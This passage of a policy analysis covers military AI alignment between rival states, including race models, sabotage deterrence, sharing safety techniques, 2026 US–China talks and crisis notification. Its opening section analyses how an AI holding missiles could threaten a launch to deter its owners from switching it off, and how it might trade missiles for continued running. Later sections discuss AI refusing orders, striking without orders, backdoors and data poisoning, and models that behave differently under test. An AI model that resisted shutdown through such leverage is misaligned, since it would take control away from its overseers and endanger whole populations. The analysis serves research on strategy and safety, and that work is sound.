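The AI's threat has to meet the same condition as any other threat. Suppose the state would lose 100 units in concessions by leaving the AI in control, and 1,000 if the AI launched. The threat works if trying to switch the AI off would raise the chance of a launch by at least ten percentage points. If the state puts that chance at 50% if it tries and 1% if it doesn't, it should leave the AI alone. If the figures are 25% and 20%, it should try to switch the AI off, because leaving it alone is almost as dangerous. To deter its owners, the AI therefore has to seem unlikely to launch if they leave it alone.

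If an AI threatened to fire missiles when engineers tried to shut it down, the government might suspect a bluff, because firing would not save the AI once they had begun to cut its power. Governments face the same doubt about their own nuclear threats. But the AI would lose little by firing if it expected to be erased anyway. Even if the government thought the threat only 15% likely to be real, it would still be deterred if leaving the AI running carried almost no risk of a launch. The threat would fail if engineers could shut the AI down before it could react, or if the missiles had a lock that the AI could not open.

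The rival can still deter the government by threatening its cities, but this restrains the AI only if the AI would lose something it values in the retaliation. The AI may also be deterring the rival from bombing its data centre, which is another way of switching it off. The rival might try to destroy the AI's 20 missiles first, and that possibility gives the AI a reason to fire them early. The state's other 80 missiles still deter the rival from an ordinary attack. But if the AI fired its 20, the rival might reasonably conclude that the government had ordered the launch.

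If the AI gave up its missiles in return for a promise that it could keep running, nothing would then hold the government to the promise. Goldstein cites later work by Fearon in which rational sides can still bargain while power shifts gradually, so it might help for the AI to hand over its missiles a few at a time, in exchange for computing time or legal protections. But the last missile would be the hardest to give up, and it alone could destroy a city.

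## Whether rivals gain from each other's alignment

An AI that takes over part of an arsenal endangers the country it could fire at as well as the country that built it. Governments usually welcome faults in an enemy's weapons, but they have reason to fear this one. Rivals may therefore share an interest in each other's alignment. The argument has four premises:

1. A failure of one state's military AI can harm its rival.
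2. That harm outweighs whatever the rival gains from facing a weaker force.
3. Each state can affect how well aligned the other's AI is.
4. A rival with better-aligned AI is not a greater threat.

If all four are true, a state should help its rival align its AI, or at least avoid making the job harder. In *America First Meets Safety First*, Brundage and Werner (2025) make a broad case of this kind for the United States and China, because both countries want humanity to survive and a superintelligent AI that escaped control could threaten it. But Brundage and Werner think the two countries' interests diverge over outcomes between the best and the worst, where relative gains and the distribution of power matter. Most failures of military AI fall between those extremes.

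### Each failure from the rival's side

In the report's first worked example, the adversary expected to lose 1 against a reliable force, gain 5 against one that would probably refuse to retaliate, and lose 50 against one that might well strike without orders. It would therefore expect to be better off by 49 if the force that might strike without orders became reliable, but worse off by 6 if the force that would probably refuse became reliable.

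If a state's military AI attacks without orders, it harms the rival even if neither government wants a war, and the rival may then feel it has to hit back. If the AI refuses orders, a rival that wants to attack or to bargain under threat benefits, but a rival with no such plans gains little. Some errors help a rival, as when a Patriot battery's failure to fire in 1991 helped Iraq, but others, such as shooting down a neighbour's airliner, help no one.

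In peacetime, a backdoor in a state's military AI benefits the rival that controls it, but in a crisis it endangers both sides by giving each a reason to strike early. If a third country controls the backdoor, the rival gets no advantage, and the third country could use it to start a war between the other two.

An AI that seized power would threaten everyone. Delaney argues that if a misaligned American superintelligence took over, China would be no better off than under American domination. Hendrycks and Khoja (*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, 2025) expect that if a country let AI systems design their own successors with little human oversight, even its allies would be gravely concerned. The case for a shared interest is clearest for an AI takeover, but that is also where there is least evidence, because no AI has seized power.

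Rivals thus seem to share an interest in weapons never firing without orders, but not in weapons always firing when ordered.

### When a rival wants its enemy's retaliation to work

A state that doubts that its own retaliation would work may respond dangerously by delegating or automating launch authority, as Soviet leaders did with Perimeter and many teams did in the war games by Schneider and colleagues.

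Suppose a state finds that its AI may refuse to retaliate, and compensates by letting officers launch on warning, which raises the yearly chance of a mistaken launch from 0.1% to 0.6%. If such a launch would do the rival 1,000 units of harm, the new posture adds 5 units a year to the rival's expected harm. The rival gains overall only if it can extract concessions worth more than that from a state whose threats it no longer fully believes. If the weapons were conventional drones and a mistaken launch would do 100 units of harm, the same change would add only 0.5 units a year, and the rival would probably prefer its enemy's AI to go on refusing.

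The state might instead respond safely, by retraining the AI or keeping some missiles with human crews. The rival would then lose its advantage but face no new danger. If the state never discovered the problem, it would not change its posture. Rivals therefore share an interest in the "always" half of reliability mainly when both have nuclear weapons and the state with the unreliable AI knows about the fault but can't easily fix it.

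There is some precedent for caring about an enemy's sense of security. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) note that the United States sometimes designed its Cold War nuclear forces to promote strategic stability rather than to win a nuclear war against the Soviet Union.

### How a race affects both sides' safety

A state can affect its rival's alignment without touching the rival's computers, by hurrying it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that if racing doubles the speed of AI development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems before the next replaces it. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI at least as good as the most competent people at every kind of mental work.)

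In 2016, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published a model of several teams racing to build a powerful AI, in which only the winner's system matters. Each team has a given capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, equal to the probability that its AI would not cause a disaster. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 whoever causes it, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e measures hostility. When e is 0, teams don't mind who wins safely, and when e is 1, they consider a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

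Take two teams that know each other's capability. The leader is ahead by d and chooses safety s. The follower can overtake by choosing a safety level just below s − d, and would then expect a payoff of about s − d. If it lets the leader win, it expects s(1 − e). Overtaking is better whenever s is greater than d/e, so d/e is the most care the leader can take without tempting the follower to overtake. With a lead of 0.2:

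| Hostility (e) | Most safety the leader can afford | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that the danger can also increase when more teams join a race and, more surprisingly, when teams know more about each other's capabilities or their own. Spying or openness will therefore not necessarily calm a race.

These results depend on strong assumptions: safety always slows development, there is one winner, each team chooses once, and a disaster hurts everyone equally. Military AI fits them only partly. Armies field many systems over many years, so a cautious state can catch up later. But a stray drone strike hurts whoever it hits more than the builder, which gives the builder less reason to be careful than in the model.

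Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe showed in 2022 that safer technology can lead racers to take so much more risk that the total danger rises. Suppose, for example, that a disaster would do 1,000 units of harm to each of two states, and that even careful development carries a 1% risk of one. Each state that cuts corners adds three percentage points to that risk, for an expected harm to itself of 30. If a new technique halves all these risks, the expected harm from cutting corners falls to 15, so each state has less reason to avoid it.

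| What a state gains by cutting corners | Total risk before | Total risk after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 1% | 3.5% |
| 40 | 7% | 3.5% |

The technique helps in the first row, where the states are careful both before and after, and in the last row, where they were already cutting corners. It backfires in the middle row, because only the danger had kept the two states careful. The example assumes that both states know the technology has become safer and that nothing else, such as a treaty or a cautious general, restrains them. Something similar could happen with weapons if better alignment persuaded two governments to give their AI the authority to fire.

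### Whether racing is unavoidable

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum dispute the common view that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which a state must race whatever its rival does. In that game, each side gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. They lower the payoff for both racing from 2 to 1 because racing raises the risk of catastrophe for the winner too. They also doubt that the winner could dominate everyone else, since rivals could steal its model or sabotage its data centres, so they lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3.

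A state then gains nothing by racing if its rival holds back, but if its rival races, it still does better to race too, getting 1 instead of 0. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that holding back makes the rival less likely to race. They also think that the United States and China were not yet in a full race at the time of writing.

They say that only the order of the numbers matters, but their result depends on a tie. If racing alone were worth 3.1 instead of 3, racing would again be the better choice whatever the rival did. They argue more persuasively that a government's race affects what its rival believes. A state that announces a race to dominate gives its rival a reason to cut corners, and may then face the misaligned forces that result.

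### When a rival's AI works too well

A state may care about its position relative to its rival as well as its own losses. Suppose it counts each unit of harm to the rival as a gain of w units for itself. The table shows how large w must be before the state welcomes a failure of the rival's AI, with invented losses:

| Failure of the rival's AI | Loss to the state | Loss to the rival | State welcomes it if w is above |
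|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal in battle | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Escaped agents that damage both economies | 10 | 50 | 0.2 |
| AI takeover | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 |
| Unbidden strike on the state | 50 | 20 | 2.5 |

A state that cares only moderately about its relative position (say, w = 0.3) would welcome the escaped agents even though they harm it. It would still want to prevent a takeover or a strike that nobody ordered. This objection therefore narrows the shared interest to a few kinds of failure.

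Better alignment can also make a rival more dangerous, since an aligned AI may serve an aggressor. A government that grounds its drones because it doesn't trust them may send them to war once engineers have fixed them. At the extreme, foreign governments may fear that an American AI that obeyed orders perfectly would let the United States threaten their survival, a possibility that Patell and Guest call "trampling". They think such dominance may well be technically impossible, but that a government that believed it was possible might start a war to prevent it.

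The United States could promise restraint, but Patell and Guest give two reasons to doubt it. The gains from breaking the promise might far exceed even a penalty that seems large today, and later leaders might have different aims. Delaney suggests that the United States could make the promise harder to break by building its AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block any attempt to create a new AI without that safeguard. Washington might not want to accept such a strict limit. A rival would also have to believe that the AI would reliably follow the rule, so the rival would have a reason to want American alignment research to succeed.

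### Deterring AI projects by sabotage

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that fear of domination would lead states to threaten to sabotage any rival AI project that seemed close to giving its owner overwhelming power. They called this new kind of deterrence mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's "mutual assured destruction". The clearest trigger would be AI that designs its own successors without human researchers. Hendrycks and Khoja recommend that states agree on steps of escalation, discuss what they will not tolerate, and let each other verify what they are building.

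Nuclear deterrence threatens an adversary with a loss if it attacks, whereas MAIM threatens to sabotage the adversary's AI project and so take away what it hoped to gain. Critics have objected that a state loses its project whether it stops voluntarily or is sabotaged, so it might as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would still push the state towards less risky methods and force it to spend heavily on defences.

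Deterrence also requires assurance that restraint will be respected, which is hard to give because the line between ordinary military AI and a bid for dominance is blurred. A state that holds back might be sabotaged anyway. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that vague limits can deter, as they do with cyberattacks on power grids, and that states can clarify those limits through talks.

Delaney breaks the prediction into three steps for a case in which China tries to stop an American project. China would have to expect near-total loss of power if the United States succeeded alone (70% likely, in his judgement), its attacks would have to delay American development by at least six months (60%), and the United States would have to back down rather than risk a world war (60%). Multiplying these gives about 25%. The figures are one researcher's estimates, but they show how a prediction can be unlikely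 even when each of its steps is more likely than not.

MAIM might also worsen misalignment. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out an argument that states under MAIM would need AI that strongly favours its owner, watches rivals and counters them by any means short of open escalation. Training an AI to prevail over powerful human opponents might teach it to seek power in general. They are unsure how much this would matter, since states would train AI to serve their own interests anyway. Deterrence might also slow development and give researchers more time to solve alignment. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that the net effect is unclear.

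Sabotage that cuts a data centre's power delays a model without changing what it learns, but sabotage that corrupts training could leave the rival with a working military AI that nobody can trust. Delaney mentions that China might plant malicious code in American training runs, or merely claim to have done so, to keep the United States from using its models for sensitive work. That would limit American power, but a state that deployed the model anyway might lose control of it. Delaney also suggests that supporters of MAIM might not want AI companies to adopt the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can see into their projects and sabotage them. Those security gaps would also let attackers plant backdoors.

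### What Washington and Beijing say about losing control

Chinese officials have warned about losing control of AI since at least September 2024. A safety framework issued that month under the country's cyberspace regulator did not rule out that AI could gather resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). A 2025 version added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and made "preventing loss of control" a principle. In July 2026 Xi Jinping said that AI should "always remain under human control", and in September a Chinese diplomat at the United Nations urged governments to be cautious with military AI to avoid miscalculation and an arms race.

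On 16 November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published 青原's essay *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to meet the practical challenges of global AI governance"). 青原 (2026) wrote that frontier models already show signs of breaking free of human constraint, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect and even threaten human survival. The essay also warned that misjudgements by military algorithms could quickly escalate a conflict, and that no country can manage such risks alone. This comes close to the premise that one state's AI failure can harm its rival.

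*Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The post cautions that some may read the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and that it does not call for slowing down. 青原 also does not expect early cooperation on weapons. The essay says that declining trust between the great powers has made joint work on military AI difficult, and it proposes starting with less sensitive subjects such as climate warnings and disaster relief.

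Chinese officials and commentators also use the danger to criticise the United States. In *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口"锅"？* ("Who will take the blame for AI slipping out of control?"), published on *Qiushi*'s website, 钟言 (2026) cited the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face as proof of what happens when a country leaves AI to the market and pays too little attention to safety. The worry may still be sincere, but a government that blames its rival for a problem may be less ready to admit having the same one.

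American statements have been less consistent. In January 2025 Donald Trump spoke of AI becoming "the rabbit that gets away", which Brundage and Werner took as a sign that he understood the risk of losing control. By September 2026 he was saying he had no concerns about AI causing human extinction (Constantin 2026, *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*). He also called safety concerns a "hoax" and said the only guardrail needed was a "high IQ" president (TechSpot, *Trump calls AI safety concerns a "hoax"*). Yet later that month the White House announced a dialogue with China on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", its new name for AI, along with a channel for reporting incidents (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

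Trump met Xi again in Shenzhen in November and said afterwards that they had agreed on "joint guardrails". Faisal (2026), in *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*, quotes the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying that both leaders wanted humans involved in any military decision and that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Bessent added that this had nothing to do with competition. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how the agreement would work. China's record of the meeting is short and adds little.

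The agreement covers actions that no one ordered, where the two countries' interests overlap most. It goes further than the Biden–Xi statement of 2024 because it includes major conventional operations as well as nuclear ones, but "major" could leave out the drone strikes and ship boardings that might start a crisis. Chatham House, a London research institute, sees little chance at present of turning such promises into enforceable limits. The United States does not want a treaty to constrain its companies, and China cannot accept inspections that would give outsiders access to its models and training.

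## Sharing alignment techniques and safety evidence with a rival

Even without inspections or binding limits, a state can help a rival keep its military AI under control by sharing techniques, such as a way of training drones not to attack without orders. It can also share evidence, such as test results for its own drones, to try to convince the rival that the state's own AI is under control.

Sharing alignment techniques can change how a rival's forces behave. If China adopted an American training method, Chinese drones would be less likely to attack American ships without orders, whether or not Beijing admitted using it. But the method might also teach China how to build better drones. Safety evidence, by contrast, changes only what the rival believes. Convincing test results could lower q, the rival's estimate of the chance of an unprovoked strike, but they could also show the rival how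 to defeat the weapons tested.

### How the United States helped its nuclear rivals

The closest precedent for sharing techniques is American help with nuclear safety. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding (2024), in *Keep your enemies safer*, compared four cases:

| Possible recipient | Years | Technology | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 1961–63 | Basic | Shared |
| China | 1990–99 | Complex | Withheld |
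| Pakistan | 1998–2003 | Complex | Withheld |
| Russia | 1994–2007 | Complex | Shared |

The United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links (PALs), the coded locks inside nuclear weapons, in the years of the Berlin and Cuban missile crises. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) note in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that the early locks were simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets, and that both sides clearly gained from preventing accidental escalation. Soviet engineers needed only the idea to build the locks themselves.

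Complex safety systems are harder to share because much of what engineers know about them is tacit. They learned it by building and fixing the systems and could not fully write it down. Ding found that transferring this knowledge requires engineers from both countries to work closely together and trust each other. American weapons scientists built such relationships with their Russian counterparts after the Cold War but had much weaker ties with Chinese and Pakistani scientists. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) concludes that this lack of earlier contact impeded cooperation with China and Pakistan, even though circumstances tended to favour sharing.

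Recipients, for their part, feared that American equipment might contain a backdoor, such as a hidden switch that would let Washington disable their weapons. A country that builds its own lock from a general description has much less reason to fear this.

Four cases are too few to separate the effect of trust between engineers from that of good relations between governments. Russia in the 1990s was on fairly friendly terms with the United States and was struggling to guard its nuclear material, so the United States had unusually strong reasons to help. The Soviet case is a more useful guide for the United States and China today, because it shows that governments can give each other simple help even when they deeply distrust each other.

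### Safer weapons may be kept at higher readiness

Peter Feaver, who named the always/never dilemma, worried that a state with safer nuclear weapons might keep more of them ready to fire. According to RAND, American officials had the same worry about Pakistan and treated it as a reason not to share permissive action links (PALs).

The same could happen with drones. Suppose a rival keeps 200 armed drones near a border, and each has a 1% chance per year of attacking without orders, for an average of two such attacks a year. A shared technique cuts the chance to 0.2%. If the rival still deploys 200 drones, the average falls to one attack every two and a half years. If it trusts the drones enough to deploy 1,000, the average returns to two a year, and the state that shared the technique will face five times as many drones in a war.

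RAND compares safety techniques to seatbelts and brakes, which could help Chinese organisations "drive faster and more dangerously". More controllable AI could make China a stronger competitor. It might also lead commanders to field systems that are slightly safer but still unreliable, and one of these might start a crisis.

This objection is strongest when the rival is holding back because it distrusts its own AI. If a rival is already fielding drones as fast as its factories can build them, making the drones safer will not lead it to field more, so the technique would mainly prevent accidents. Helping a reckless rival may therefore be safer than helping a careful one. The Department of War's decision to accept imperfect alignment for the sake of speed suggests that some governments are closer to the reckless case.

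### Which alignment techniques are like a simple lock

Ding's distinction suggests asking whether a rival could use an alignment technique after reading a few pages about it.

Some techniques are easy to share because a state could explain them in a paragraph and the rival could build its own version without installing any foreign software. One is to put a drone's weapon release behind a separate lock that its AI cannot open. Another is to test a model under deadlines, since GPT-5.2 was restrained in Payne's war games until it faced one.

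Some alignment techniques are hard to share because they depend on a particular model or on engineers' experience. Monitors that read a model's internal activity have to be fitted to that model, so one that works on an American model may fail on a Chinese one. Training a model to obey lawful orders but not unlawful ones probably depends on thousands of examples and many small choices that engineers learn by trial and error. To help a rival with this, engineers might have to study the rival's military model or show the rival their own, which neither government is likely to allow.

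A rival that offers a ready-made set of training examples as a compromise could use it to plant a backdoor in the recipient's model. Souly and colleagues found that about 250 corrupted documents were enough to do this, so a cautious recipient would have to check every example or refuse the set.

A state that explains its backdoor scanner to a rival also shows the rival what a hidden backdoor must avoid. A permissive action link (PAL) protects a weapon even if the enemy knows how the lock works, as long as the enemy doesn't know the code, but a backdoor scanner has no equivalent of the code.

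AI has one advantage over nuclear weapons here, because much of its safety research is done openly. Bucknall and colleagues report that Chinese researchers overtook British ones in 2017 as Americans' most frequent foreign co-authors on AI safety papers, and still held that position in their data. Some tacit knowledge is therefore probably already passing between the two countries, though it reaches universities and companies more easily than weapons programmes.

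### What rivals could safely work on together

Bucknall and colleagues asked whether cooperation in each of four areas of technical safety research would advance AI capabilities in general, help the rival catch up, expose secrets or give someone a chance to do harm.

| Area | Example | Main dangers |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Proving how much computing power went into training a model | Inspectors learn about hardware and security; one side hides a flaw that lets it cheat |
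| Protocols | Agreeing what counts as an AI incident | One side shapes the standard to suit itself |
| Infrastructure | Sharing computers or testing software | The rival uses them to build more capable AI, or tampers with them |
| Evaluations | Designing tests together | Tests reveal secrets, or methods for getting the most out of a model |

They judged verification and protocols the easier areas for cooperation, because rivals can often limit the work to claims and methods that both already know. They did not rule out the other two areas. For example, testing software that measures whether a chatbot gives false or biased answers exposes much less than a joint test of cyberweapons.

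RAND is more cautious about technical work and describes three ways safety research can make AI more capable. First, a technique may be directly useful for either safety or capability. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly, can teach it to follow Communist Party ideology as easily as American values. Second, a team can repurpose a safety tool, for instance by using a test of hacking ability to train a model to hack better. Third, research into how models work internally, which scientists do mainly to make AI safer, has occasionally inspired more efficient designs.

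RAND therefore thinks it may be safer to discuss subjects such as risk management, incident reporting and thresholds for dangerous behaviour. It sees some truth in the objection that China's skilled researchers will discover most American techniques anyway, but argues that a lead of even a few months could matter if AI progress speeds up.

In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Matt Sheehan (2026) of the Carnegie Endowment offers a rule of thumb for harder cases. If a technique would make a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable, he writes, Americans would probably want even their adversaries to adopt it. This seems sensible for the civilian dangers he has in mind, such as models that help people design new diseases. For weapons, the rule doesn't account for how willing commanders are to use the system. A general might send a drone to the front because of a technique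 that added nothing to its speed, range or intelligence.

### Why test results are poor evidence for a rival

A state that wants to lower its rival's estimate of q could publish tests showing that its AI almost never fires without orders. But the results might reveal a weakness, for example that the AI is reliable except when it sees a certain radar pattern. Engineers need to know this to fix the fault, but an enemy could reproduce the pattern to make the state's drones fire on a neutral ship. Publishing only the average result across all tests would reveal less, but it would reassure the rival less, because an average could hide a serious fault that appears only in rare conditions.

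A state would be especially reluctant to share results on refusal, since these are evidence about r, and a high refusal rate might invite an attack. But if it publishes results on unordered attacks and says nothing about refusals, its rival may suspect that the refusal rate is high, because a state with a low rate would gain by publishing it. Two rivals could avoid this suspicion by agreeing in advance to exchange only results on unordered attacks.

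The two states could also agree on how much detail each may see. Under the Open Skies Treaty, members fly unarmed observation planes over each other's territory with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. The observed country may inspect the plane first or supply its own. For AI, the state that owns the system might run agreed tests on its own computers and release only agreed figures. Such an arrangement may not last, since the United States and Russia have both left the treaty.

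A state could also stage the results by choosing easy scenarios or training its model on the test questions. Bucknall and colleagues note that such training can inflate a model's score even when nobody intends to cheat. A model that recognises the test may also behave better than it would in battle, so a government could present misleading results in good faith.

Finally, the tested model might not be the one that controls the weapons. A government could show its rival a well-behaved version and deploy another. It could also do this without meaning to deceive anyone, if it tuned the model for military use after the test or replaced it a month later.

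Suppose a rival thinks there is a 50% chance that a state's AI is safe. A safe AI would pass the tests 95% of the time, but an unsafe one would pass 60% of the time because the tests are easy to stage. The table shows how confident the rival should be that the AI is safe after it passes, and how much that confidence would increase with better tests.

| Test | Unsafe AI that passes | Chance the AI is safe after a pass |
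|---|---|---|
| Easy to stage | 60% | 61% |
| Hard to stage | 10% | 90% |
| Hard to stage, but a 30% chance that it covered the wrong model | 10% | 78% |

The last row assumes that the rival learns nothing from a test of the wrong model. If states with unsafe AI are more likely to swap models, the rival should be less than 78% sure.

Researchers are working on ways to make safety evidence harder to fake. Bucknall and colleagues describe "verifiable audits", whose reported results an outsider could check, and methods for confirming that a model was trained on a particular set of data. Mathematical proofs that a system meets its specification would be stronger evidence, but the methods are far from ready for language models or complex agents. None of these techniques would prove which model is connected to a state's missiles. Rivals that develop verification tools together also risk "verification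 backdoors", hidden flaws that let one side appear to comply when it does not. The suggested remedy is to develop the tools in public and pay large rewards to anyone who finds a flaw.

In 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to try out methods for verifying a treaty, and this joint experiment helped arms control agreements progress. It is an encouraging precedent for verification, but an AI, unlike an explosion, may behave differently when inspectors are watching.

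### AI safety in parallel

Sheehan's proposal, "AI safety in parallel", requires less than proof. The United States and China would each make AI safer for its own reasons, whatever the other did, while warning each other about new threats and sharing methods of testing for them. Binding agreements would be welcome but not necessary. Each side could learn from the other, because American researchers have more experience of testing the most advanced models, while Chinese regulators have spent years running a system of compulsory registration and testing.

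The exchange would also help each government judge the other. Without information, leaders will tend to assume that the other side is ignoring safety to win, which gives them a reason to do the same. Sheehan does not expect officials to trust their counterparts' promises, but technical discussion makes it fairly clear whether the other side has thought seriously about a danger. Serious thought is harder to fake than a promise.

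This evidence is modest, but it has the advantage of revealing little about any particular weapon. However, a government can understand a risk and still decide to take it, as the Department of War did when it accepted imperfect alignment. So Chinese officials who learned that American engineers understood misalignment would not necessarily lower their estimate of q.

MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, also favour parallel action over negotiation. They suggest that officials share ways of testing models before release, training them to do what users intend and keeping them inside secure environments. Officials could also discuss how to make open-source models more secure, but Washington should not use the talks to press China to restrict its own. They would keep chip exports and Chinese access to American models off the agenda,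 and Sheehan likewise warns against letting China trade safety measures for chips. MacCarthy and Schonander also cite two people who want the governments to go further. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, hopes for agreements that would put some limits on Chinese AI and modest ones on American AI, and the analyst Paul Triolo thinks the two governments could define red lines on autonomous military escalation.

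### The US–China talks of 2026

An earlier attempt, a May 2024 meeting in Geneva on military uses of AI, had gone badly. The United States sent technical experts, China sent political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion drifted into politics and trade, according to MacCarthy and Schonander.

They trace the revival of talks to April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown weaknesses in software. The company gave selected organisations access to the model so they could strengthen their defences, but none of them were Chinese, and it turned down a request from a Chinese think tank. When Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, they agreed to a dialogue between their governments. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, initially described its purpose as keeping advanced models away from "nonstate actors", which does not require either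 government to reveal much about its own forces.

The first round took place in September, as part of wider trade negotiations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that during Xi's visit to Washington later that month, the two governments agreed to hold another round in November and set up a channel for AI incidents. Holding the talks alongside trade negotiations gives them senior attention, but makes the bargaining over chips that Sheehan warned about harder to avoid.

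On 10 November Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement "firmly in command", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This exchange would share techniques but not evidence about either country's weapons, since military versions may differ from the models that companies release. Testing methods are among the more sensitive techniques to share because they can show a rival how to draw out a model's full capabilities.

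Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Their public positions differed, as Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports. In an interview the next day, Bessent said the two had agreed on human control, but he did not mention any exchange of testing methods or any way to check the promise, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He also said that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Washington had tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips that Monday.

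The two presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they are also expected to settle tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce.

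## Joint response when one state loses control of its military AI

Sharing techniques and test results may make a state less likely to lose control of its military AI, but it could still happen. Suppose a state has 40 uncrewed warships patrolling a sea it shares with a rival. One morning the ships stop responding to orders, including an order to halt. They are heading together towards a naval exercise by the rival, and will have the rival's ships within range in about five hours. The state's officers can't tell whether the cause is a software fault, a hacker or an objective of the AI's own.

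### Whether to tell the rival

The state that owns the ships can warn its rival or keep quiet and try to regain control. Suppose that keeping quiet carries a 30% chance that the ships open fire and the rival mistakes this for a deliberate attack, starting a war that the owner values as a loss of 100. If the owner warns the rival and the rival holds back, the chance of war falls to 5%. But the rival might instead respond to the warning by seizing some disputed islands, a loss of 80 to the owner. On these figures, the owner should warn the rival only if it thinks the rival is less than 33% likely to seize the islands.

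Arrangements made before the crisis can change this choice. If the two states have promised to report such failures, an owner that stays silent appears to have intended the attack, so war becomes more likely when its ships open fire (say, 45% instead of 30%). If the owner has kept some ships with human crews, the rival can take less from it, and the owner might lose 40 instead of 80 if the rival attacks.

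| Arrangement before the crisis | Expected loss from silence | Loss if rival holds back after warning | Loss if rival attacks after warning | Warn if chance of attack is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 5 | 80 | 33% |
| Promise to report | 45 | 5 | 80 | 53% |
| Crewed reserve | 30 | 5 | 40 | 71% |
| Both | 45 | 5 | 40 | any chance |

With both arrangements, the owner does better to give the warning even if it is certain that the rival will attack.

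The rival could also promise not to exploit a warning. It would be tempted to break that promise, but its own fleets might fail too, and it gains from hearing about other states' failures. If seizing the islands would bring it 20 and each future warning would save it 25, the prospect of one more incident makes restraint worthwhile. This reasoning fails if the rival expects the attack to end the rivalry for good.

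### What the Cold War agreements require

The United States and the Soviet Union made three agreements that bear on the fleet. The Cuban missile crisis led to one of them, the *Memorandum of Understanding Between the United States of America and the Union* (1963), which set up the hotline as a telegraph cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a backup radio link through Tangier. Each government had to keep its end working and deliver messages promptly to its head of government, but neither had to send any. American negotiators had thought it unnecessary to list in advance when leaders might use the line. During the 1967 Arab–Israeli war, Washington used it to prevent misunderstanding of American naval movements in the Mediterranean. According to Russia Matters' *U.S.-Russian and Multilateral Agreements to Prevent War*, Barack Obama used it in October 2016 to warn Vladimir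 Putin against interfering in the American election through hackers.

The *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (U.S. Department of State, 1971) requires each side to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that involves a possible nuclear detonation and could lead to nuclear war. The side that owns the weapon must try to make it harmless or destroy it. Each side must also report unidentified objects detected by its missile-warning systems, and signs of interference with those systems, if they could lead to nuclear war. In other unexplained nuclear incidents, each side must act to reduce the chance of being misinterpreted, and may ask the other for information.

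The duty to notify suits the case of the lost fleet, since the owner would not need to know why the ships had stopped answering before reporting them. But the agreement covers only nuclear incidents, so it would not apply if the ships carried only non-nuclear missiles. China is also not a party to it.

The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement covers conventional forces. It followed incidents in the late 1960s in which American and Soviet ships bumped one another and made threatening manoeuvres. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the agreement requires ships to keep a safe distance when they watch the other navy, and forbids them to simulate attacks on its ships or shine lights at their bridges. Each side also normally gives three to five days' notice of actions that could endanger ships or aircraft, passes information about incidents through naval attachés, and meets the other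 every year to review the agreement. In 1985 the US Navy secretary, John Lehman, said that incidents were "way down" from their earlier level.

Naval staffs negotiated the agreement in only two nine-day sessions. Smith, in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, attributes this speed to the agreement's practical subject and to the staffs' success in keeping it away from political attention. The agreement has not prevented every provocation. The U.S. Naval Institute recounts that in April 2016 two Russian attack aircraft made low, close passes over an American destroyer in the Baltic.

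The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement relies on captains to obey its rules. An AI-controlled fleet that ignores its state's order to stop presumably won't keep the safe distance its state has promised either. The agreement would still help in such a case because officers from the two sides meet every year, so they know whom to call and have some idea whether to believe them.

### A notice that was sent and did not arrive

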